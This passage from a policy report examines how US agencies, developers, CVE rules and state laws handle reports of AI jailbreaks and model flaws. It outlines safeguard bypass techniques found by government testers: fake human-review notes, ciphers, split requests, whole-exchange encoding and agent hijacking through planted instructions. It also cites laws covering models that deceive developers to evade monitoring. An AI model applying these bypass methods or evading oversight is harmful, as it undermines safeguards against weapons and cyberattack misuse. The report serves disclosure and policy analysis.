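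| Affected users | Who and where they are, how many, what they lost, how serious the harm was | Nothing |
| Broader impacts | Spread to other systems, effects on business and on critical infrastructure, the access an attacker needs | That an ordinary account is enough |
| Mitigations | What anyone has done about it, such as going back to an earlier model | Nothing, unless the developer has responded |
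| Attacker | Identity, methods, tools, efforts to hide | The type of attack |
| Technical data | The hostile prompt and the response that shows it worked; whether it is new | The prompt, the response and whether the technique is new |

CISA says it welcomes incomplete reports, so the blanks would not disqualify this one. They do show that the checklist's designers had in mind an intrusion with an attacker, a victim and traces on a network. Prompt injection fits the checklist much better, because a successful attack often involves victims to count, lost data to describe and a product to patch.

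### What CISA does with a report

A company emails JCDC or fills in CISA's encrypted web form, and a partner that uses the form should also notify JCDC by email. CISA sorts the report, checks whether it is valid and analyses it alongside other reports. It then removes identifying details and adds information from other sources. If the matter needs more work, CISA can discuss it with partners during this process. It may then share its findings with companies, other federal agencies, state and local governments or foreign partners, and it may publish them.

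The sender can partly control who sees a message through the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels for sensitive information. Red means that only its recipients may see it, and clear means that anyone may.

CISA's list of possible responses includes warning victims, sharing ways to detect an attack, and exposing or disrupting the attackers and the servers they use. The fact sheet assigns no specific step to the FBI or the NSA. They are among the federal agencies to which CISA may pass a report, and the usual division of labour then applies, with the FBI pursuing whoever was responsible. Both agencies had attended the Reston exercise, and an FBI official closed it, but a company reading the fact sheet cannot tell when either would learn of its report.

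In return, CISA offers companies government support, a trusted group to work with, and the protections of the 2015 information-sharing act. The act covers AI-related information only if it counts as a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure". The fact sheet doesn't commit CISA to answering by a deadline or to telling the reporter what happened.

### Where a jailbreak report stops

Suppose a researcher with no connection to JCDC finds a universal jailbreak that gets a popular hosted model to write working attack code and explain how to make a chemical weapon. The playbook doesn't cover the chemical weapon part of the report, because it involves a risk to human life. CISA's advice to follow one's own procedure is reasonable for a company with a safety team, but an independent researcher has no such procedure.

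The half about attack code can go forward, but CISA asks people not to put unpublished proofs of concept in an ordinary JCDC report and directs them to its vulnerability disclosure page instead. A new jailbreak is an unpublished proof of concept because it is a working demonstration that few people know about. The researcher therefore ends up in the five-step process for software flaws, which usually leads to a patch and a public notice.

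CISA would have trouble confirming a report that stayed with JCDC. The checklist has no place for how often the technique worked, so an analyst who got a few refusals might wrongly dismiss the report. The AI Safety Institute was better placed to check, since it had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, but CISA's published steps do not include sending reports to the institute.

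If CISA confirmed the jailbreak, most of its listed responses would not help, because there would be no victim to warn and no hostile server to block. It could warn other developers whose models might share the weakness, and several of the largest were already taking part in JCDC's AI work. Beyond that, CISA would depend on the model's developer to fix the weakness. It had no scale for deciding whether a jailbreak was serious enough to take to the White House or an agency with stronger powers.

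### Whether the playbook is still in use

CISA's director, Jen Easterly, called the playbook a major milestone and promised regular updates. She left on January 20, 2025, six days after publication, when President Trump took office. Axios had already reported that JCDC's future was in doubt because Republican leaders in the Senate wanted to abolish CISA. Alex Levinson, Scale AI's head of security, said his company would keep sharing information even if the programme closed.

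There is no public sign that CISA has withdrawn or revised the playbook, or used it to handle a flaw in a model. CISA has lost many of the people who would do that work. It had about 3,400 federal employees when the playbook came out and roughly 1,000 fewer by May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, as saying that the agency no longer had "the bench strength" to advise policymakers on how the threat was changing.

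The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for a new body to do much the same job, an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). Existing centers let companies in one sector, such as banking, exchange warnings about attacks. The AI-ISAC would be the first to cover a technology instead, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The plan made Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House cyber director's office responsible for it. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, could not say when the center would be finished and described the work as an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

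The best evidence that the playbook had fallen out of use is a warning that CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued on September 8, 2026. They said six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, were training models on answers from American models, a technique called distillation. The agencies urged model developers, cloud platforms and resellers of access to share more intelligence with one another. JCDC's AI group existed for this purpose, but MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* mentions neither the group nor the playbook. This is only suggestive, since a news report can leave things out. The Fable 5 jailbreak in June should have been another occasion to use the playbook, but CNAS found that the government had no standing process for handling it.

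In October President Trump gave a large part of JCDC's old role to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and critical infrastructure. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in it. Four weeks later, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA still had no visible part, and that experts said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result.

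CISA still does some AI work with companies. It helps run Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026, and the clearinghouse discloses flaws through VINCE, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. But Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. The playbook has no obvious successor at CISA for flaws in the models themselves.

### The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110

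Reporting under the playbook was voluntary, but President Biden had also made some reporting mandatory through Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president demand information from industry. It required developers of the largest models to tell the Department of Commerce about their training runs, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The largest models were generally those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

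The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users reaching those abilities, which was sensible because a jailbreak can remove safeguards within hours. But companies reported only on their own tests, and outsiders who found a jailbreak after release had no duty to report it under the order and no channel for doing so.

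The reports went to BIS, the bureau that runs export controls. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to collect them every quarter, but had not finished it when President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. The reporting duty rested on that order, so it ended too. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo written while the order was in force, had warned that the next administration or the courts might do away with it.

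### Two designs for an early warning

The memo was a short version of a longer proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), which applied the structure of vulnerability disclosure to what models can do. "Finders", such as company staff, government testers or independent researchers, would report a dangerous ability to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them. The aim was to give defenders as much time as possible before the public, and therefore attackers, learned of the ability.

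A capability report calls for different work from a report of a software flaw. The skill that makes a model good at breaking into computers is often the same one that makes it good at programming, so there may be nothing to patch. The repairs have to happen elsewhere, such as in the networks the model could attack. In an example from the Federation's memo, a developer discovers before release that its model can find and exploit flaws on its own, and it tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA checks the claim, then pays the developer to run the model on the systems of power companies and other operators so that they can fix the flaws first.

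O’Brien and colleagues identified four gaps that stood in the way:

- Nobody had reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, or agreement on which capabilities were dangerous.
- Companies and researchers had several reasons not to tell the government what they found.
- The reports that companies had to make under Executive Order 14110 did not travel well between agencies.
- No agency clearly owned some of the risks, especially newer ones such as models that deceive people or act on their own.

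Their proposal assumed there would be better tests and addressed the other three. Many of the experts they interviewed thought the existing definitions were too vague. As a result, companies afraid of being blamed for not reporting might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, as has happened at the American hotline for child abuse material, while companies unsure of their legal protection might report nothing.

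The Federation wanted Congress to make BIS the coordinator and legally require large developers to report to it. It estimated a starting budget of $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. That is $8,000 to $80,000 a report. Separate working groups would handle chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, manipulation, and loss of control over AI. The AI Safety Institute would handle anything outside these categories, and the president and the National Security Council would take over if hundreds of lives were at stake.

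BIS was a debatable choice. It already received the reports under the executive order and knew the industry, but it is a regulator, and companies may hesitate to share information with an agency that can restrict their sales. The memo lists as alternatives CISA, which had long experience passing warnings between companies and agencies, and the AI Safety Institute, which was not a regulator.

Neither proposal covers safeguards in much detail, and both would have needed an addition to deal with jailbreaks. Defenders who know that a model can carry out cyberattacks may not hurry if they believe its safeguards hold. News of a universal jailbreak should change their plans, so the coordinator would have to match each jailbreak report with what it already knew about the model. No office existed in 2024 to do this, and Congress did not create one.

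Some of the ideas returned in 2026. In *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, Gold (2026) reported that President Trump signed an order in June calling for a system through which companies would submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". Gold Eagle resembles the Federation's example of using a model to find flaws in critical systems before attackers do. The memo had also mentioned targeted export controls as one possible government response after checking a report. The Department of Commerce used them against Fable 5 in June 2026, before the review system or Gold Eagle was in place.

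## 2025 to spring 2026: model flaws go to developers and government testers

No federal office had the job of receiving jailbreak reports in early 2025, so researchers took them to anyone who would respond. In November 2024, Dave Kuszmar had found a ChatGPT jailbreak, later called "Time Bandit", that got the model to explain forbidden subjects, including how to write malware. Kuszmar could not reach anyone at OpenAI, which referred the researcher to Bugcrowd, a company that collects flaw reports for other firms. According to DigitPatrox, which carried an interview by the news site BleepingComputer, Kuszmar thought the flaw too sensitive to give to a third party. Kuszmar tried CISA, the FBI and other agencies but got no help. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that the agencies showed no interest.

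This is one person's account, but the FBI's part is easy to believe because there was no victim or suspect. CISA has less excuse, since it sponsors VINCE and could have directed Kuszmar there. Kuszmar eventually filed a report through VINCE, according to SC Media, and the case moved quickly after that.

CERT/CC told OpenAI about the jailbreak on December 16. Its staff reproduced it several times in a row. Each time, ChatGPT removed the prompt, warned that it broke the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. CERT/CC published its notice on January 30, 2025, 45 days after telling OpenAI. By then OpenAI had mitigated the flaw, according to CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). The notice described the method in outline, which is less risky once the developer has changed the service. Christopher Cullen wrote the notice, and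 a year later he wrote the patch that SGLang's maintainers ignored.

On April 25 CERT/CC published a second notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Kuszmar had reported one of the jailbreaks and Jacob Liddle the other. Kuszmar's worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, with almost the same wording each time. CERT/CC had written to five developers on March 6, to Meta on March 18 and to X on April 8, 17 days before publication. It reported that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, but it printed only a statement from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the model's architecture. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many services at once.

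These two cases show that the system for reporting software flaws can handle a jailbreak when someone reports one. In the April case it also told seven competing developers about the same weakness, which no single developer was likely to do. But CERT/CC could not make them respond, and most researchers would have gone to the developer without thinking of a software coordinator.

### What developers accept

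The best evidence on developers' own programmes is still the 2025 study by Piao and colleagues. They took their 264 vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They then looked for a policy on each vendor's website, on the main platforms for bug bounties (payments to outsiders for reports) and through search engines. They found 168 policies or contact notices. About 40% of the vendors paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 vendors offered only an email address or similar contact. The rest had no policy or contact notice.

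They then sorted the vendors by how they treated flaws specific to AI.

| Approach | Vendors | What a researcher finds | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Some guidance on reporting AI flaws | Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Silent | 115 | A way to report flaws, with no mention of AI | Cursor, Samsung, Zoom |
| Restrictive | 103 | No way to report anything (96 vendors), or an explicit refusal of AI flaws (7) | Otter, Tripadvisor |

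The proactive companies handled AI reports in three ways. Nine, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted. Another 29, including Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, mostly added AI products or types of attack to an existing list. The remaining eight, OpenAI among them, kept AI issues out of their main programmes and sent them to a separate form or address that paid nothing. OpenAI's reason was that such issues are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. Anthropic took the opposite view and extended its bounty to universal jailbreaks. A researcher whose jailbreak worked on both companies' models could therefore have earned a reward only from Anthropic.

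Companies whose policies did not mention AI flaws did not always refuse reports of them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had such a policy but had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on a user's machine. Of the 33 companies that paid for AI flaws and published their rates, 20 used the same scale as for ordinary bugs, nine paid more and four paid less. Ten vendors ran invitation-only programmes whose terms the researchers could not see, so the study probably understates what companies accept.

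Many AI products are built on another company's model, so someone who gets a shop's chatbot to misbehave can't easily tell whether the fault lies in the shop's software or in the underlying model, and the shop may not say whose model it is. Ordinary software has this problem too, but usually in a milder form. Nearly half of the model providers in the study mentioned AI flaws in their policies, against 17% of the other vendors. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies using somebody else's model either pass reports on or tell researchers where to send them. For ordinary software, a coordinator often passes reports on, and CERT/CC did so for jailbreaks in the two cases above.

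### The legal risk of testing a model

A researcher who tests a model without permission could in theory face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring such charges over good-faith security research. It defined that research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer. The policy was still in place in April 2026, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research law. But it only guides prosecutors' discretion, and Congress has not made it law.

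The policy came out six months before ChatGPT and does not mention AI. It fits a test of prompt injection well, particularly if the researcher attacks only their own accounts. Whether it covers jailbreaks depends on whether a refusal is a security measure. The policy also requires the research to make the service or its users safer, but stopping a model from explaining nerve agents mainly protects people who have never used it. A sympathetic prosecutor could read the requirement broadly enough to include that. Research into whether a model is biased or makes things up would be harder to fit in, because it involves no security flaw.

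The Justice Department's policy may not matter much for someone who types prompts into their own account, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren* already makes it hard to call that hacking. The greater risk is that the company will close the account, sue for breach of its terms, or bring a civil claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, none of which the policy prevents. Copyright law does not protect testers from these actions either. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for people testing generative AI, reasoning that their main problem was companies suspending their accounts, which the act had not caused.

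The remaining protection is the developer's own promise not to take legal action against researchers. Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of those that did not. The promise normally covers only testing that the policy allows. If a company lists jailbreaks as ineligible, a researcher who reports one might have no protection, and would have to ask the company first or accept the risk.

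### What CAISI and the UK institute found

Government testers had permission to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. CAISI had 2024 agreements with both companies, and the UK AI Security Institute also worked with them. In September 2025 the companies published accounts of what the two institutes had found.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the fuller of the two. The institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4, before and after release. Anthropic gave them a great deal to work with:

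- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released;
- versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected;
- the design of the safeguards, a list of known weaknesses, and the detailed rules on which requests to block;
- the classifiers' scores as they worked, so that testers could see how close an attack had come.

An outsider like Kuszmar sees only whether the model answers, while a tester with the scores can tell that one phrasing triggered the classifier less strongly than another and build on it. During the busiest periods, Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day.

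The testers got past the classifiers in one attack by adding false notes to the text claiming that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic classed this as prompt injection and patched it. The testers also hid harmful requests in ciphers or broke them into harmless-looking pieces, which led Anthropic to improve its detection. The most serious finding was a universal jailbreak that encoded the whole exchange so that the usual detection missed it. Anthropic decided that blocking this one technique would leave others like it open, so it rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards. The testers had also built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak until it became universal, and Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its defences when it published its account.

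CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes two previously unknown flaws that CAISI's work with OpenAI uncovered in the company's agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer and visit websites for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. The researchers combined the flaws with an attack that plants instructions in what the agent reads, and took over another user's agent about half the time. The attacker could then control the computer the agent was using and act as the user on any website where the user had logged in. Neither the flaws nor the planted instructions would have worked alone, which shows why it is risky to divide reports neatly into software bugs and AI flaws.

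From May to August 2025, the British institute tested whether GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent could be made to help with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute prototype safeguards, models without guardrails and access to internal monitoring tools.

All of this depended on the companies' consent. Neither institute could demand access to a model, set a deadline for a repair, stop a company from releasing a model with a known weakness, or make it publish what had gone wrong. The public accounts come from the companies, which described problems they had dealt with and may have omitted findings they decided not to act on. Still, Anthropic admitted that a false note could defeat its classifier entirely and that one jailbreak had forced a redesign, and a company writing purely for publicity would probably have left those out.

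Other developers could read the general descriptions in September, but the arrangement had no procedure for sending them the universal jailbreak so that they could test their own models. CERT/CC had sent developers the weaker jailbreaks for that purpose in April. Researchers without an agreement also had no obvious way to reach a developer through the institutes. CAISI signed more agreements in spring 2026, which were also voluntary.

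### CISA's staff and budget

CISA was in a poor position to fill these gaps. Most of the roughly 1,000 employees it lost left in 2025, through buyouts, early retirement and layoffs. One employee told Cybersecurity Dive that about 2,200 remained, and many contractors had also left after the government abruptly cancelled their contracts. Virtually all of its senior officials had left by the middle of the year, and CISA reportedly moved some remaining staff to immigration enforcement, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026). The reasons were partly political. A source told Axios that the name CISA reminded President Trump of its former director, Chris Krebs, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election.

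The White House proposed deep cuts to CISA for both 2026 and 2027. Its 2026 budget would have removed 1,083 positions. Reports of the 2027 proposal differ. Axios reported a cut of as much as $707 million and 766 full-time jobs, while MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reported $385 million and about 867 positions.

Meanwhile, the administration had begun hiring again. In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told a House committee that CISA, which then had about 2,200 employees, should have about 2,800, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* (2026). By September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. On November 25 the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people, expected more than 400 others in the coming months, and was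 no longer subject to the usual hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026). These hires would bring CISA close to Mullin's figure but leave it about 600 short of the 3,400 employees it had at the start of 2025. A week before the announcement, Michael LoSapio, the nominee to run the agency, declined to tell senators whether he would ask for more money.

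Nobody outside CISA knows how the losses affected its work on AI. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reported that in August House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to find out how the cuts had affected CISA as a whole and whether anybody had replaced the lost expertise. CERT/CC kept publishing notices on jailbreaks and SGLang because its staff work for Carnegie Mellon, not CISA. JCDC looks worse off. *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (Federal News Network, 2025) reported that the future of the agency's work with companies was in doubt five months after CISA published the AI playbook.

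MITRE, a nonprofit organisation, runs the CVE catalogue under a contract with CISA. In April 2025 that contract came within a day or so of running out before CISA extended it. The programme nearly shut down, according to Computer Weekly's *Amid uncertainty, Armis becomes newest CVE numbering authority*. The scare had a lasting effect in Europe, where DIVD, a group of Dutch volunteers who find and report flaws, later moved its numbering work from MITRE's supervision to that of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. In *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA*, DIVD blamed budget cuts and shifting priorities in the United States. But a year after the scare, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik told a conference that the programme's money was secure and that "funding has never been an issue".

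### AI companies join the CVE programme

Cerkovnik, who leads the CISA branch that coordinates disclosures, said in the same speech, on April 14, 2026, that AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) connects her appeal to the surge in new reports. The programme had published 18,247 records so far that year, 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco, who tracks the figures, expected about 70,000 by December, up from 48,171 the year before. A week before the speech, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws on its own. By June, the monthly number of high- and critical-severity records was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before that announcement, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research group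 that follows AI progress.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies Cerkovnik's audience had most in mind, are now both CVE Numbering Authorities. OpenAI already was one when she spoke, and had published its rules for assigning CVE numbers the previous November (OpenAI, 2025). *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became one on July 28, 2026.

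Their new role mainly concerns flaws found by AI. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial, lets leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws their models find in other people's software. A person must check each finding, and the company must first confirm that no other authority covers the product. If the software's maker is not an authority itself, the AI company can publish the flaw after 72 hours, provided nobody else has. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 suspected flaws to the maintainers of the affected software.

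The numbers also put pressure on CISA, the authority of last resort. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, CISA's Daniel Larson described growing queues, half-finished reports, and flaws in abandoned projects with no obvious owner. Gamblin told the same forum not to panic, arguing that CVE exists to name flaws and that only a small share of them ever need urgent action. He may be right about the risk, but people still have to work through the queue of reports.

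None of this required AI companies to number flaws in their own models. OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks from numbering, and generally also excludes flaws on its servers, where ChatGPT runs. Under that policy, the agent hijacking that CAISI demonstrated in 2025 would probably not have received a number.

### Can a jailbreak get a CVE?

The CVE Program's rules do not settle whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. The *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, define a vulnerability as either a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or any set of conditions that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A jailbreak usually does not meet the first definition, but it could meet the second if a developer's ban on weapons advice counts as a security policy.

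Two rules favor assigning a number. An authority may not refuse one only because the product is AI, a principle that dates from a 2024 revision preserved on The Mail Archive. An authority that cannot decide after an honest effort should assign one.

By contrast, Rule 4.1.6 says that getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not count as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or was built with a specific flaw. The rule makes sense for antivirus programs, which always miss some malware and could otherwise get a new CVE each time a criminal rewrites a virus. Classifiers and trained refusals are imperfect in much the same way, so the rule probably excludes most jailbreaks. It might not exclude the false notes about human review that defeated Anthropic's classifier, because they appear to have exploited a specific mistake in how Anthropic built it,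 and that flaw had a patch.

The maker of the product normally decides first whether a flaw gets a number. If the flaw is still private, a researcher who disagrees has to go through a dispute procedure. If the flaw is public and the maker has refused, or has announced in advance that it won't assign numbers, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists and can have another authority assign the number within 72 hours. OpenAI's policy is arguably such an announcement, so a determined researcher could force a decision by publishing a jailbreak. This creates an awkward incentive to publish, which coordinators usually try to delay.

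Actual cases suggest that prompt injection in a product gets a CVE identifier but a jailbreak of a model does not. CERT/CC normally includes CVE identifiers in its notices, as it did for SGLang, but it listed none in either of its 2025 notices on jailbreaks. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, lists 29 CVE records under the category for programs that pass text to a language model without making it safe. One concerns GitLab, a platform where programmers store and review code, and gives the exact versions affected. Another, from November 2026, is close to a jailbreak because a logged-in user of a program called OpsTree REMS could persuade its chat assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. But like GitLab, that program has a version number and customers install it themselves. Twenty-nine records is very few for such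 a common weakness, and many similar flaws may be listed under other categories.

The CVE Board, which oversees the programme, heard a similar view from its AI working group, which had drafted guidance on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers. The group stressed that most problems arise in the applications built on models, not in the models themselves. The records so far match that view, but partly because the rules make flaws in applications much easier to record.

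A number would be less useful for a jailbreak than for a software bug, since customers of a hosted model have no fix to install and no stable version to check. The rules also call for separate numbers when products do not share the faulty code, so the jailbreak that worked on eight services in April 2025 might have needed eight. The benefit would be a common name, which would let Google ask whether a technique reported to Anthropic was one it had already seen. The rules require the programme to consider changing its guidance if agreement develops about a problem that resembles a vulnerability but is not clearly one. By summer 2026 there was no such agreement about jailbreaks, and officials who wanted to discuss the one in Fable 5 had no shared name for it.

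## 2025 and 2026: laws that require or protect reports

Almost every report described so far was voluntary. The main exception, the reporting duty under Executive Order 14110, lasted less than fifteen months. Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report certain incidents involving their models to the state. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027, and a 2022 federal law will eventually require critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks. These laws concern incidents, and none clearly requires a developer to report a jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone.

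### What California requires

People usually call California's law SB 53, after its bill number. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "frontier developer" is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has begun to. The total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. These companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). An event counts if:

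- someone tampers with a model's weights, steals them or gains access to them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

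A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

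A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also use the reporting portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to, but the office only has to review developers' reports. Cal OES may share reports with the federal government. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will see only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

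The Attorney General can sue only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the act if they don't.

### New York, Illinois and the federal law of 2022

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to changes that she signed on March 27, 2026. The changes aligned the act with California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

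New York kept a shorter deadline than California. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after deciding that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't put off the deadline by delaying its conclusion.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as drawing heavily on the other two. The bill legislators passed set reporting deadlines of 72 hours, or 24 where life might be at risk, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. The law's main addition is a yearly audit of large developers by independent firms, starting in 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier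 AI Systems*. The act takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the start of its core duties, including incident reports, a year later.

The federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), does not mention AI models. It requires companies in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These duties begin only when CISA finishes a rule to implement them. CISA proposed one in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and later targets of May and September 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the final version went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 11. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule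 Nears Completion* (2026) projects that it will take effect in early 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Does a jailbreak without harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force) | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Cal OES, or the police or another authority within the 24 hours | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | No |
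| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | A state office, or the police or another authority within the 24 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | Almost certainly not |
| 2022 reporting act (federal, rule not final) | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 after a ransom payment | CISA | A subpoena, then court action | No |

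### A jailbreak and a theft under each law

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets a leading model to give expert help with making a nerve agent. The model's developer is large enough for every law in the table to apply. The researcher tells the developer, which confirms the jailbreak and expects a fix to take two months. Nobody else seems to have used the jailbreak.

The developer would not have to tell California, because nobody has died and nobody has accessed the weights. The provision on deception covers models that deceive their developers, so it does not apply to a person's jailbreak. The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. New York's act would very probably not require a report either. The 2022 act applies only to an event that "actually jeopardizes" an information system or the information on it, and the model is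 running normally. The developer could spend the two months fixing the jailbreak without telling any public body, or could decide not to fix it.

If the jailbreak helped with hacking, SB 53 would have an even larger gap, because its cyberattack provision covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directed a jailbroken model step by step could do more than $1 billion of damage without triggering that provision. A state lawyer could argue that the model had escaped its developer's control, but that wording better fits a model acting on its own than one following a user's instructions. The 2022 act would require the hacked companies, but not the developer, to report the attacks, even though the developer might be the only one that knew how the attacker had carried them out.

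SB 53 does put some indirect pressure on the developer. A frontier developer may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large one must follow the safety framework it has published. The company in this example would be taking a legal risk if it told customers that its safeguards against chemical weapons were working. If its framework promised a particular response to such a finding, failing to respond that way could lead to a fine, so for jailbreaks the company's own promises may matter more than the incident rules.

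Suppose a thief exploits a flaw in the developer's server software and copies the model's weights. California would require a report only if the theft led to death or injury, which might take years or never happen. New York would probably do the same. This is odd, because the theft of weights is among the hardest losses in AI to undo.

The 2022 act fits the theft much better. Copying the weights is a serious loss of confidentiality, so a developer covered by the act would have to tell CISA within 72 hours. Large AI developers would probably be covered, because information technology is one of the 16 sectors and the proposed rule generally applies to companies above the federal size limit for a small business. But the rule is not yet final, so none of the laws in the table currently requires a report of the theft.

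### Filings and enforcement so far

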